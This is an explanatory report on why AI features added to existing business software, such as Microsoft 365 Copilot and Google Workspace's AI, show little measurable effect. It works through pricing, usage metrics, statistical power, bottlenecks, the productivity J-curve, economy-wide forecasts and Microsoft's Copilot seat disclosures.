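# Why AI features added to existing products often show little measurable effect, and how the gap between promise and result has been documented

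## What an AI feature is and what would count as an effect

An AI feature is a function that runs on an AI model and that a software company adds to a product it already sells. Examples are a button in an email program that drafts a reply and a panel in a spreadsheet that writes formulas on request. Since 2023 most established software companies have released such features, and many of their customers have paid for them. Use has grown fast, but results are harder to find. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 89 per cent of executives in a four-country survey saw no effect of AI on labour productivity (output per worker or per hour).

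How much a lack of measurable effect matters depends on whether it concerns the vendor that sells the software, the customer firm that buys it, or the user who works with it. One can benefit when another does not. A vendor can earn revenue from licences that nobody uses. A user can finish work half an hour earlier without the employer selling anything more. A customer firm can benefit from a feature that costs the vendor more to run than it brings in.

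### How a vendor adds AI to a product

In the simplest arrangement, the existing program calls a model from a screen the user already knows. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Word, Outlook, Excel and the other Office programs, works this way. According to Microsoft's training material, the user types a request in a program such as Word, and the software adds relevant material from files, emails and meetings that the user already has permission to see, a step known as grounding. The software sends the request and the added material to a large language model, runs security, privacy and compliance checks on the answer, and returns it to Word, where the user reads it and decides what to keep. Reading and correcting a draft takes time, which is easy to forget when counting the minutes saved.

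An agent goes further and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026) gives examples ranging from a weekly status update, through a briefing document with its own spreadsheet and slides, to an analysis of months of product data.

Vendors charge for AI features in several ways, including as a separately priced add-on. Fortune (2023) reported Microsoft's announcement that Copilot would cost $30 per user per month on top of plans that then ran from $12.50 to $57, so a firm on the cheapest plan would pay more than three times as much as before. Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* still listed the price as $30 in December 2026. Each licence, called a seat, covers one user and is charged for whether or not that person ever uses the product.

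A bundle includes the feature in the price of the larger product. Google switched to one in January 2025. Dischler (2025) explained in *Google Workspace enables the future of AI-powered work for every business* that a customer who had paid $32 per user per month for a standard plan plus the AI add-on would now pay $14, $2 more than the plan had cost without AI. Microsoft sells bundles as well, to smaller firms.

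Agents have brought back usage-based billing. Microsoft's smaller business customers pay one cent per "credit" for long agent tasks. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* that a light task costs at most $3, a medium one up to $7 and a heavy one more, and that the default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month. That limit comes to $40, which is more than the price of an enterprise seat.

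A product built around AI differs from an existing product with an AI feature added, though the boundary is blurry. *A Grey Literature Review of AI-Native Applications* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered 106 blog posts, industry articles and software projects and found no settled definition of "AI-native". It offers a useful test, which is what remains of a product once the AI is removed. Google Search would still be a search engine without its AI answers, while Perplexity, which composes answers instead of listing links, would have nothing to offer. Cao, Li and colleagues also expect some existing products to become AI-native over time, much as Microsoft Office moved from disk to the cloud.

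The same split exists among companies. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a typology of how organisations use AI, describes AI-native firms as starting at the frontier, with AI development as their core business, rather than reaching it in stages. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared such startups with non-AI startups of the same industry and age and found them 25 per cent smaller at similar valuations. They credit much of this to AI inside the product rather than AI tools added to existing work. But valuations reflect what investors expect rather than what a firm has earned, and these companies never had old routines to change, so the result is a poor guide to what happens when a forty-year-old insurer switches on an assistant in its email program.

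### The chain from access to accounts

Several things have to happen in order before an AI feature affects anyone's financial accounts. People need access to it, they have to use it regularly, and it has to make some task faster or better. The customer firm then has to turn that improvement into more output or lower costs. Finally, the vendor has to gain revenue, renewals or profit.

Suppose a firm with 1,000 office workers and no other AI buys an email and document assistant at Microsoft's price of $30 per seat per month. Every other number in the example is invented to show the arithmetic.

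**Access.** The firm would probably begin with a pilot, a time-limited trial with a small group, such as 50 people for three months, before deciding on wider use. If it likes the outcome, it buys all 1,000 seats for $30,000 a month. At this point it can measure the number of licences, which Microsoft's usage report lists as "enabled users". It reaches scaled deployment only when the tool is in routine use across the teams or processes it was intended for. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's business customers, treats it as a central lesson of earlier research that a first adoption does not imply effective deployment.

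**Regular use.** The software's logs record who uses it, but the number of regular users depends on how "active" is defined. Microsoft's report counts a licence holder as active if they submitted at least one prompt to a Copilot feature in the chosen period, which can be as long as 180 days. Just opening the Copilot pane does not count. This measure treats someone who asked for one summary the same as someone who uses the assistant every day, so separate counts of prompts and active days are needed to distinguish them. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 are active in a typical month. Even a high message count would be hard to interpret, because ten prompts about one email may mean that the tool is helpful or that its earlier answers were bad. Chatterji and colleagues warn against treating message volume as a complete measure of economic importance.

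Suppose each active user drafts 30 emails a month with the assistant and saves two minutes on each, after reading and correcting the draft. That saves one hour a month. Usage logs can't measure this saving because they don't record how long the same emails would have taken without help. Someone has to time the work with and without the assistant. The cleanest method is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets the feature, so that the two groups differ in nothing else on average. Quality has to be measured separately, because the replies may be clearer, or they may just be longer, in which case recipients lose part of the time saved by reading them.

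**The customer firm.** The 600 active users now save 600 hours a month. If an hour of their time costs the firm $60, that is worth $36,000 a month against a bill of $30,000, a modest success. But the firm realises that value only if it uses the hours, for example to serve more customers or pay for less overtime. If it does, labour productivity rises by a little under 0.4 per cent, since 1,000 people work about 160,000 hours a month. Studies of firms often measure productivity by sales per employee, which also changes with prices, exchange rates and the loss of one big client.

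Profit is an even less direct measure of the feature's effect. It is usually measured as EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), a form of operating profit. Suppose the firm's EBIT is $25 million a year. It rises by $72,000, or 0.3 per cent, if every saved hour turns into money, and falls by $360,000, or 1.4 per cent, if none does, because the firm pays for the feature either way.

The vendor can book the sale as soon as the customer signs, before anyone has used the assistant. A sale of 1,000 seats adds $360,000 to its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at one date. Use matters later, when the contract comes up for renewal. It also affects profit, because the vendor pays to process every prompt but, at a flat price, earns no more from a heavy user than from an idle one. With metered agents, the vendor's revenue does depend on use.

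Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is an unaudited figure that each company defines for itself. The tax-software company Vertex's *Definitions of Certain Key Business Metrics* defines it as the latest month's recurring revenue multiplied by twelve. Other companies add up the annual value of all contracts active on the last day of the period. US regulators expect listed companies to define such metrics clearly and explain the calculation, according to KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020). Because ARR is a yearly rate, it can't be compared directly with quarterly revenue. CIO Dive reported that in late 2025 Salesforce put the ARR of its agent product above half a billion dollars, alongside quarterly company revenue of $10.3 billion.

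Bundling makes it hard to tell how much revenue an AI feature brings in. If a vendor raises everyone's price by $2 and includes the AI, its revenue goes up, but nobody outside the company can tell how many customers would have paid the extra $2 without the AI.

### What "no measurable effect" can mean

Sometimes "little measurable effect" means there was no effect. Perhaps the licenses went unused, or checking the AI's drafts took as long as writing them would have. Users may also have spent the time they saved on a longer break, which is an effect for them but not for the firm.

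It can also mean that the effect was real but too small to separate from ordinary variation. The example firm shows how easily this happens. A common rule of thumb gives the size of experiment that has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference:

n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

Here n is the number of people or firms in each of the two groups, d is the true difference between the groups, and s is the standard deviation, the typical spread of the outcome across people or firms. In the email example, if drafting an email takes about ten minutes, with a standard deviation of five minutes between people, and the assistant saves two minutes, n is 16 × (5/2)², or 100 people per group. A large employer could run that study in a month.

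Detecting the same benefit in company accounts would take more than 11,000 firms in each group, according to the formula, if yearly growth in sales per employee has a spread of 10 percentage points between firms and the effect is 0.375 points. That figure assumes that firms are randomly assigned to get the assistant, which almost never happens. For comparison, Chatterji and colleagues used OpenAI's own customer records to link usage to the accounts of 417 public companies. Revenue per employee tended to be higher at companies with more messages and more active users per employee, but they judged the estimates too imprecise for a strong conclusion. Even a more precise estimate would not have measured an effect of AI, because they were studying whether productive firms use the tool more. ChatGPT is also a product built around AI, not a feature added to an older one.

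An assistant can therefore pay for itself without a visible effect in the accounts, but that is no reason to assume a hidden benefit exists. The margin of error determines which gains a study can rule out. A finding of zero, give or take 0.1 per cent, rules out the gain in the example, while a margin of 3 per cent is compatible with that gain, a much larger one, or a loss.

An effect can also go unmeasured. A firm that gives the assistant to all its staff at once, without having timed any work beforehand, has no baseline to compare the results with. Bundling makes this the normal case, because the feature arrives with the next renewal whether or not anyone planned a test. Comparison groups have also become less clean. Microsoft's price page shows that by December 2026 eligible Microsoft plans included a basic AI chat and an assistant in Outlook at no extra cost. A firm that compares workers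 who have a $30 seat with workers who don't is therefore comparing more AI with less AI, and a small difference between them is weak evidence about the value of AI itself.

### Which evidence observes which link

Most kinds of evidence cover one or two links of the chain, so researchers have to infer the rest. Chatterji and colleagues describe part of the trade-off. Surveys reach many firms, including those that use no AI, and can include questions about obstacles, but they rely on people's recollections and estimates. Usage records measure activity exactly, but only in one product. Experiments can show an effect on a task, and its size depends on the worker, the task and what people do with the output.

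| Kind of evidence | Link it observes | What it would show for the $30 assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' disclosures | Access; vendor's revenue | Seats sold, ARR |
| Usage records | Access; regular use | Active users, prompts, active days |
| Product experiments | Use and results when chance decides which customers get a feature | Difference in activity, sales or renewals |
| Workplace trials | The task | Minutes per email, quality of the reply |
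| Executive surveys | Customer firm's results, by self-report | A manager's estimate of the gain |
| Pilot counts | The step from trial to scaled deployment | Whether 50 seats became 1,000 in routine use |
| Company accounts and official records | Customer firm's output and profit | Sales per employee, EBIT |
| Enforcement cases | Whether a vendor's claim about any link was true | Proof behind an advertised time saving |

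## Economic theory: why a useful feature may not show in the accounts

A feature can save its users time every day with little change to a firm's accounts. Economists have several explanations, and the simplest is that most of a firm's working hours are spent on tasks the feature doesn't affect.

### A small share of the work

The gain for a whole firm is the product of four numbers:

firm-wide gain = share of hours affected × share of staff using the tool × time saved × share of saved time turned into output

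Suppose the firm with 1,000 office workers and 160,000 working hours a month gets a better assistant than the one that saved two minutes per email. The inputs are again invented. The assistant helps with tasks that fill 20 per cent of working hours, and half the staff use it, so the 500 users spend 16,000 hours a month on these tasks. If it cuts that time by 25 per cent, it saves 4,000 hours. If half of the saved time goes into extra output that the firm can sell, that is 2,000 hours, or 1.25 per cent of all hours worked, and labour productivity rises by 1.25 per cent.

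The assistant in this example works as intended and is worth much more than it costs. Each user saves eight hours a month, and the firm puts four of them to use. At $60 an hour, those four hours are worth $240, while the seat costs $30. Even if the firm also pays for the 500 unused seats, it spends $30,000 a month and gets back $120,000. It would break even at a productivity gain of about 0.3 per cent.

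The 1.25 per cent would be hard to detect in the accounts. It is only an eighth of the spread assumed earlier for yearly growth across firms, so a randomised comparison would need 1,024 firms in each group to detect it.

Executives expect gains of about this size. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the survey in which 89 per cent of executives had seen no effect on productivity, respondents expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

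Because the four numbers are multiplied together, small disagreements about each can produce a large disagreement about the gain. Doubling all four raises the gain sixteenfold, to 20 per cent. The multiplication is also one reason why experiments can show much larger gains than the accounts do. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, an essay reviewing the evidence, notes that people in controlled studies often get training and instructions to use the tool. Such a study may measure the time saved quite accurately, but the training and instructions push the share of staff using the tool close to 100 per cent.

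### Bottlenecks

The calculation so far treats a saved hour as equally useful wherever it falls. In practice work passes through a series of steps, and speeding up one step leaves the others as slow as they were. Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the total time that the step takes, and s is the factor by which the step gets faster. Suppose a firm needs ten days to prepare a proposal for a client, with two for drafting and eight for gathering facts, legal review and approval. If an assistant halves the drafting time, f is 0.2, s is 2, and the speed-up is 1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 1.11. The client gets the proposal after nine days. If drafting were twenty times faster, the speed-up would be 1.235, and even instant drafting would still leave eight days of work.

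*Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip design, applies this reasoning to data from a 2019 study of 5,928 software developers at Microsoft. The developers spent about 44 per cent of their time on tasks that AI can now help with, such as coding, testing and documentation. If AI made all of those tasks ten times faster, the developers would get through their work only 1.66 times as fast.

The formula follows one proposal from start to finish, but the result can be worse when many proposals compete for the same reviewer. If a single lawyer can approve five proposals a week, faster drafting lengthens the queue, but the firm still finishes five a week. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, describes the same problem in hardware design, where AI agents can produce more candidate designs than engineers and test systems can inspect. The number of accepted changes then falls even as the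 number of candidates rises.

A faster draft can also make the queue longer when it contains errors. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose tasks arrive at random and wait for human attention. The average wait before anyone starts on a task is

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m

where m is the average human time per task, ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, and c is the spread of task times relative to their average. AI lowers m. But if a few drafts contain errors that slip past review and take hours to repair, c goes up, and it enters the formula as a square.

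In an example with invented numbers, insurance claims reach one clerk every 80 minutes on average, and each takes exactly an hour to process by hand. Claims wait an average of 90 minutes before the clerk starts on them. With an AI draft, the clerk needs only 20 minutes to check a claim, but one draft in twenty hides an error that later takes ten hours to repair. The average time per claim falls from 60 minutes to 50, so a manager who looked at average handling time would report a 17 per cent improvement, but the average wait rises to almost five and a half hours.

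Working by hand isn't always better in the model. If claims arrive every 61 minutes, the unaided clerk is close to overload and the average wait is 30 hours. The assistant cuts that to about 15 hours, even counting its errors, because it frees some of the clerk's capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that overloaded reviewers have good reason to check fewer drafts, so scrutiny drops just when errors do the most harm. These results are theoretical, and only workflow data could show how many offices resemble the clerk with 80 minutes between claims.

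In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies the bottleneck argument to the whole economy. Production depends on many "weak links", and growth won't speed up until AI has taken over the great majority of them.

In all of these arguments, one part of the process improves and the rest stays fixed. But a firm can move people from drafting to review, and an agent that also gathers facts raises f. If the assistant halved the three days of fact-gathering as well as the two days of drafting, the proposal would take seven and a half days instead of nine. Reorganizing a process takes money and time, however, and the best-known argument that the gains are still to come is based on this.

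### Hidden investment and the productivity J-curve

Economists call a technology general purpose if it spreads through most industries, keeps improving and leads to further inventions, as electricity and the computer did. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that such a technology needs a lot of complementary investment before it yields a return. Firms have to train staff, redesign processes and develop new products. Most of this spending is intangible, and accountants record it as a running cost even when it creates something that lasts for years.

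Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each of whom produces $100,000 of output a year. In the first year, five of them stop their normal work to redesign how the firm handles claims. Recorded output falls from $10 million to $9.5 million with the same number of staff, so recorded productivity drops by 5 per cent. If the redesign is worth what it cost, the firm has really produced $9.5 million of sales and a new process worth $500,000, or $10 million in total. If the five had built an office extension instead, the accounts would have shown it as an investment. Chad Syverson, one of the three economists, uses almost the same comparison in a plain-language essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026).

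Some years later the new process lifts output to $10.6 million with the same 100 people. Output per worker really is 6 per cent above its starting level, but the records now overstate total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour, capital and other inputs combined. The redesigned process has become an input, but no one has recorded it as capital, so its contribution looks like pure efficiency. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in a J shape. The error disappears once hidden investment and the hidden stock of capital both stabilise.

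Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate capital that nobody records. When a company's market value rose by more than its recorded investment, they treated the difference as hidden capital. Applied to American spending on computer hardware and software, the method gave a level of total factor productivity 15.9 per cent above the official one at the end of 2017. For AI, in figures from before ChatGPT, they found effects that were "small but growing". However, the method can mistake hopes, monopoly profits and sometimes a bubble in share prices for capital, which is a serious worry for AI in 2026.

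The usual precedents are electricity and computers. Electrification took a generation to show its full effect, as engineers redesigned factory layouts. Early on, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that ran through the building. The larger gains came after each machine had its own motor and could be placed wherever the work required.

The delay with computers became known as the Solow paradox, after the economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth had fallen from 2.9 per cent between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1 per cent after that (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*). According to Syverson's essay, American productivity growth recovered to nearly 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004.

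These precedents show that a technology can succeed after a long delay. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because people chose them after the fact, and few people write histories of office technologies that never delivered their expected benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves list the economist Robert Gordon's rival view that the promise of recent technology is unfounded.

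It is also unclear whether the J-curve applies to AI features at all. Under the theory, a technology that required no new processes would raise output at once, and ordinary statistics would capture the gain. A firm that turns on an assistant in its email program and changes nothing else has made no hidden investment, so any small gain should appear immediately rather than later. A firm that rebuilds its claims department around AI has a much better case for patience, and McKinsey's survey of companies also links profit gains to redesigned workflows.

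Many firms seem closer to the email example. *AI, productivity, and work*, by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, reports a survey of 734 American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers. Smaller firms put 65 per cent of their AI spending into subscriptions, services and training, and large firms 54 per cent, rather than into their own hardware or software. The paper describes adoption as "broad but shallow" and compares it to renting capital from technology companies. The spending figures don't prove that firms are merely renting a tool, because they include training, which is a complementary investment.

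### Who keeps the gain

Even a large, immediate gain from a feature can go to someone other than the firm that paid for it. The most familiar reason is competition. Suppose an accounting firm charges $1,000 for a tax return that costs it $900 in wages, and an AI feature cuts the cost to $850. If only this firm has the feature, its profit on each return rises from $100 to $150. But the feature comes in a software package that its rivals also use. One of them cuts its price to $950 to win clients and the others follow, so the profit returns to $100 and clients save $50 on each return.

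Sales per employee hardly move either. Each employee now completes almost 6 per cent more returns, but each return brings in 5 per cent less, so revenue per employee rises by only about 0.6 per cent. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a US Federal Reserve note, warn of this problem in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue. Yotzov and colleagues instead asked executives about the volume of sales per employee, which should remove the effect of prices if the executives know how much of a change in revenue came from prices. Some of this fall in price can happen even without strong competition because, as Syverson points out, a monopolist whose costs fall will normally cut its price too.

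Competition between vendors can also hold down the price of a useful feature. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, contrasts AI with the computer boom of the 1980s (quoted in Rogelberg). He says an innovator then could charge monopoly prices until others copied the product, whereas "fierce competition" between model builders now pushes prices down. A vendor whose rivals all offer a drafting assistant may have to add one just to keep its customers, and its accounts don't record the cancellations this prevents. Yet some vendors do seem able to charge more. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that software prices have risen and suggests that added AI features may be part of the reason.

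Workers can keep the gain by finishing early or working less hard, which lowers the last number in the share-of-work calculation. The clearest example comes from homes, where no employer is involved. Rogelberg describes a Stanford-led study of browsing data from 200,000 American households, in which generative AI made online tasks such as job hunting and travel planning 76 to 176 per cent more efficient. People spent the saved time with friends or watching television, which made them better off, but the benefit did not appear in GDP. An employee with a fixed salary and fixed tasks has a similar incentive to keep the gain, though an employer can add more tasks.

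Finally, users may already have a general chatbot that does much the same job, so the paid feature is worth only what it adds to the chatbot. Suppose the assistant in the first example saves 25 per cent of the time on its tasks, and a chatbot the staff already use saves 20 per cent. The assistant adds only 5 percentage points, so the firm-wide gain from buying it falls from 1.25 per cent to 0.25 per cent, although the total gain from AI is still 1.25 per cent. If the staff use only the chatbot, the vendor's usage records will make the feature look like a failure, even though the firm still gets most of the benefit.

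### What each request costs the vendor

Software has traditionally been a good business because an extra copy costs almost nothing. Once a company has written a spreadsheet program, it can sell the millionth licence for nearly pure profit, whether the buyer opens the program once a year or works in it all day. An AI feature changes this because every request uses computing power that the vendor has to own or rent. Economists call the cost of one more request the marginal cost of inference, where inference means running a trained model.

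Suppose, for illustration, that each request costs the vendor two cents. A customer who pays $30 a month and makes 200 requests leaves $26 for everything else. One who makes 1,000 requests leaves $10, and if that customer also gives an agent ten long jobs that each cost a dollar in computing, nothing is left. At a flat price, the vendor therefore earns the most from customers who value the feature enough to renew but seldom use it. The margin is even smaller for a bundled feature. At two cents a request, the extra $2 a month that Google added to its standard plan would cover 100 requests.

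Falling costs may solve the problem, but it is not obvious that a vendor's total costs will fall. Soto and colleagues report that the cost of AI chips for a given amount of computing has dropped steeply. However, memory, another large input, has become a constraint as models grow. Vendors that buy access to a model usually pay by the token, a fragment of a word. A better model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for a task. Agents can raise costs because one instruction can set off a long series of steps. A vendor can respond by limiting use, choosing a cheaper model or charging by the task. The first two make the feature less useful, and the third moves the cost into the customer firm's accounts.

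### Forecasts for the whole economy

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu applied a version of the share-of-work calculation to the whole US economy and got a very small result. His formula multiplies the share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI, the share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate, the average cost saving, and labour's share of the value produced. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in 2024, and those of Korinek, Jones and colleagues in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a 2026 working paper from the Anthropic Institute.

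| Forecast | Exposed tasks | Profitable share | Cost saving | Labour share | Gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30* | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45* | 60% | 3.1% in six years |
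| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80* | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

*This is the fall in unit cost on a logarithmic scale. These three rows use slightly different definitions from the others, and the gains come from a fuller model, though multiplying the inputs gives nearly the same results.

Acemoglu's estimate and that of Aghion and Bunel differ tenfold, although they use the same formula. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI can affect and how many of those are worth automating. Better models should raise both numbers, so an estimate from 2024 could well be out of date. But Acemoglu has not raised his estimate, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, puts at roughly 0.55 per cent over a decade as of June 2026.

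The formula may also understate or overstate the gain. It counts savings on existing work but leaves out new products and faster research. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that average savings per task overstate the gain wherever AI's mistakes create extra work.

Other forecasts are far higher. Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity for ten years, or about 16 per cent in all (cited in Yotzov and colleagues). In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be very high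 for a rich country.

Most of the effects in this range would be too small for a single firm to detect. Acemoglu's estimate is less than 0.1 per cent a year and Aghion and Bunel's is about 0.7 per cent, and neither could be distinguished from the normal variation in sales per employee. Only an effect close to that of the extreme scenario, about 2 percentage points a year, would be hard to miss.

### Late or absent

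The argument that AI's gains are delayed is hard to disprove. Syverson writes that slow measured productivity growth, even alongside wide adoption, does not indicate that AI lacks effects, and that with earlier technologies the measurements could understate the gains for well over a decade. He may be right, but an explanation that allows for ten years of null results can excuse any null result, including one from a feature that does nothing. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in October, in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, that Apollo had found "zero financial payoff" from AI outside Big Tech. Someone who believes in the J-curve could read this as the low point before gains appear, while a sceptic could read it as the final result. To be useful, the delay explanation has to specify where and when the gains should appear.

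Soto and colleagues propose checking whether productivity grows faster in sectors highly exposed to AI, such as information and finance, than in the rest. By July 2026 those sectors were growing somewhat faster, but the trends across sectors had stayed fairly consistent over time. Syverson made a similar comparison and found a positive link between a sector's use of AI and its productivity pickup, but it was too weak to rule out chance. Leaving out retail more than doubles the link, though he admits that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky. A widening gap between exposed sectors and the rest would favour the "late" explanation, especially if the gap was not already widening before AI arrived.

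The timing in national figures is ambiguous. American labour productivity has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, against 1.5 per cent in the 2010s. Erik Brynjolfsson, another of the J-curve's three authors, argued in early 2026 that the country was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI, and Syverson also notes that it began when AI investment was still small. Something else must have started an acceleration that began before firms were using generative AI, though AI may have added to it since.

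Within firms, the hidden investment is a better test, because a firm can count the hours it spends on training and redesign. Performance should dip and then recover at firms that spent heavily, a pattern researchers have also reported in profit margins, and firms that started earlier should be further along. If firms that rebuilt their work three years ago perform no better than those that began last year, it is hard to argue that the gains are merely late. Delay also can't explain a missing gain on the task itself. If trained, regular users spend as long on an email with the assistant as without it, reorganising work won't make that version of the tool save time. A much better model may, but it would need a new test, and the earlier result would still stand.

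Baslandze and colleagues asked executives how much AI had raised their firms' productivity and, separately, how much it had changed revenue and employment. The productivity gains that executives reported directly were larger than those implied by their answers on revenue and employment. Baslandze and colleagues attribute the difference to delayed output and to quality improvements that revenue does not yet reflect, though executives may also be overestimating the gains. If delay is the reason, the implied gain should catch up with the reported one. The implied gain was about 0.6 per cent in 2025, and executives expected it to reach about 1.8 per cent in 2026. Yotzov and colleagues recorded a three-year forecast of a 1.4 per cent gain, which can be checked around the end of 2028.

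## Vendors' disclosures: what sales of AI features amount to

An AI feature's effect should appear first in sales, because a vendor can book a sale before anyone has used the product. Rough estimates based on Microsoft's and Salesforce's disclosures suggest that by the middle of 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce's Agentforce each accounted for a little over 3 per cent of their company's revenue, and sales of both were growing fast.

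Neither percentage comes from audited accounts. Microsoft has published a number of seats, which readers have to multiply by a price to estimate revenue. Salesforce published its own measure of annual recurring revenue (ARR), but reportedly stopped publishing it for Agentforce in December 2026.

### Seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft began selling Copilot to businesses in November 2023 but did not disclose the number of paid seats for more than two years. On 28 January 2026 it reported 15 million (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). Businesses and other organisations then had about 450 million paid Microsoft 365 seats, so about one in thirty included Copilot.

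The seat count excludes consumers and employees who use only Copilot Chat, the free assistant. Microsoft told investors there were "multiples more" of those employees. The count therefore understates how many people use some form of Microsoft's AI at work, but it may overstate how many use the paid product, because some seats are unused.

Six months later, the number of paid Copilot seats had doubled to more than 30 million. Law (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*, reports that Microsoft added more than twice as many seats between April and June as in the quarter before. Since it added about 15 million over the two quarters, it must have added roughly 5 million in the first and 10 million in the second, which puts the April total at about 20 million.

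| Results published | Paid Copilot seats | Microsoft 365 commercial seats | Share with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 450 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | about 20 million | 450 to 470 million | about 4.4% |
| July 2026 | over 30 million | 450 to 470 million | about 6.5% |
| October 2026 | no new figure | 470 million | 6.4% if seats stayed at 30 million |

The October total of 470 million comes from *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026). Microsoft gave no new Copilot count that month, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave growth rates, which *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) lists. Daily users had risen by almost 50 per cent in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, and the number of customers with over 50,000 seats had grown more than eightfold. The share in October was therefore probably above 6.4 per cent, but nobody outside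 the company can say by how much, since a fivefold rise could mean going from one million daily users to five million or from four million to twenty million.

Growth had sped up before then. In January, Microsoft reported that seats had increased by 160 per cent over the year, which implies about 5.8 million seats in January 2025. At that rate, the number of seats doubles in almost nine months, but the next doubling took six months.

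Packaging may explain part of the increase. In 2026 Microsoft launched E7, a plan that combines Copilot with its previous top plan, E5, and with tools for managing security and agents. Law reports that hundreds of large customers bought millions of E7 seats in its first two months. Microsoft probably counts these among the 30 million, in which case some of the new Copilot seats belong to firms that mainly wanted something else in the package. Three very large contracts also matter, covering about 1.1 million seats delivered or promised. EY is rolling out E7 to 400,000 employees, NHS England is extending Copilot to 505,000 staff, and HSBC has committed to 200,000 seats.

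In January, when the share was low, Greg DeMichillie, an analyst quoted by Foley, concluded that Office "isn't much of an advantage" in getting people to pay for AI, though he allowed that Microsoft might have integrated it badly. He pointed out that OpenAI had claimed about 35 million paying users the previous summer, mostly consumers, without an Office suite to draw them in. Copilot was close to that number by July, so his conclusion now looks premature, although OpenAI's count will have grown as well.

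### What the seats are worth

*Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) calculates that 15 million seats at the list price of $30 a month bring in $5.4 billion a year. At the same price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion, or 3.3 per cent of Microsoft's $331 billion revenue in the year to June 2026.

Copilot's actual revenue that year was almost certainly lower. Foley mentions recent discounts, and most of the seats sold between April and June had contributed only a few weeks of revenue by the end of the year. But the estimate covers only one product. It leaves out GitHub Copilot, the assistant for programmers, which had 4.7 million paid subscribers in January, and what customers pay for agents by the task.

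It also leaves out Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, which probably earns the company much more from AI. Nadella said in January that Microsoft had built an AI business "larger than some of our biggest franchises". He can't have meant Copilot alone if its seats were worth at most $5.4 billion a year. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of the $625 billion in cloud orders then outstanding. A vendor can make a lot of money renting computers to AI companies while its own AI features remain a small business, so an "AI revenue" figure that combines the two is of little use for judging the features.

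Price rises are another source of confusion. Microsoft had announced higher licence prices for the middle of 2026, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros estimated that an average increase of $2 a month across 450 million users would bring in $10.8 billion a year. An increase that most customers would hardly notice could therefore earn as much as Copilot's 30 million seats in July would at list price.

Microsoft's accounts combine revenue from Copilot, upgrades to more expensive plans and price rises in one line. Its *FY27 Q1* results show that commercial cloud revenue from Microsoft 365 grew by 17 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Seats grew by only about 5 per cent, from 446 million to 470 million, so average revenue per seat rose by roughly 11 per cent. The business highlights in the release do not list Copilot separately, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that 11 per cent came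 from each source.

There is some evidence that Copilot helped. At constant exchange rates, growth in the same revenue line rose from 14 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 18 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in July that upgrades including Copilot and E7 were behind the acceleration. That is plausible, since the timing fits the doubling of seats, but it also fits the planned price rise.

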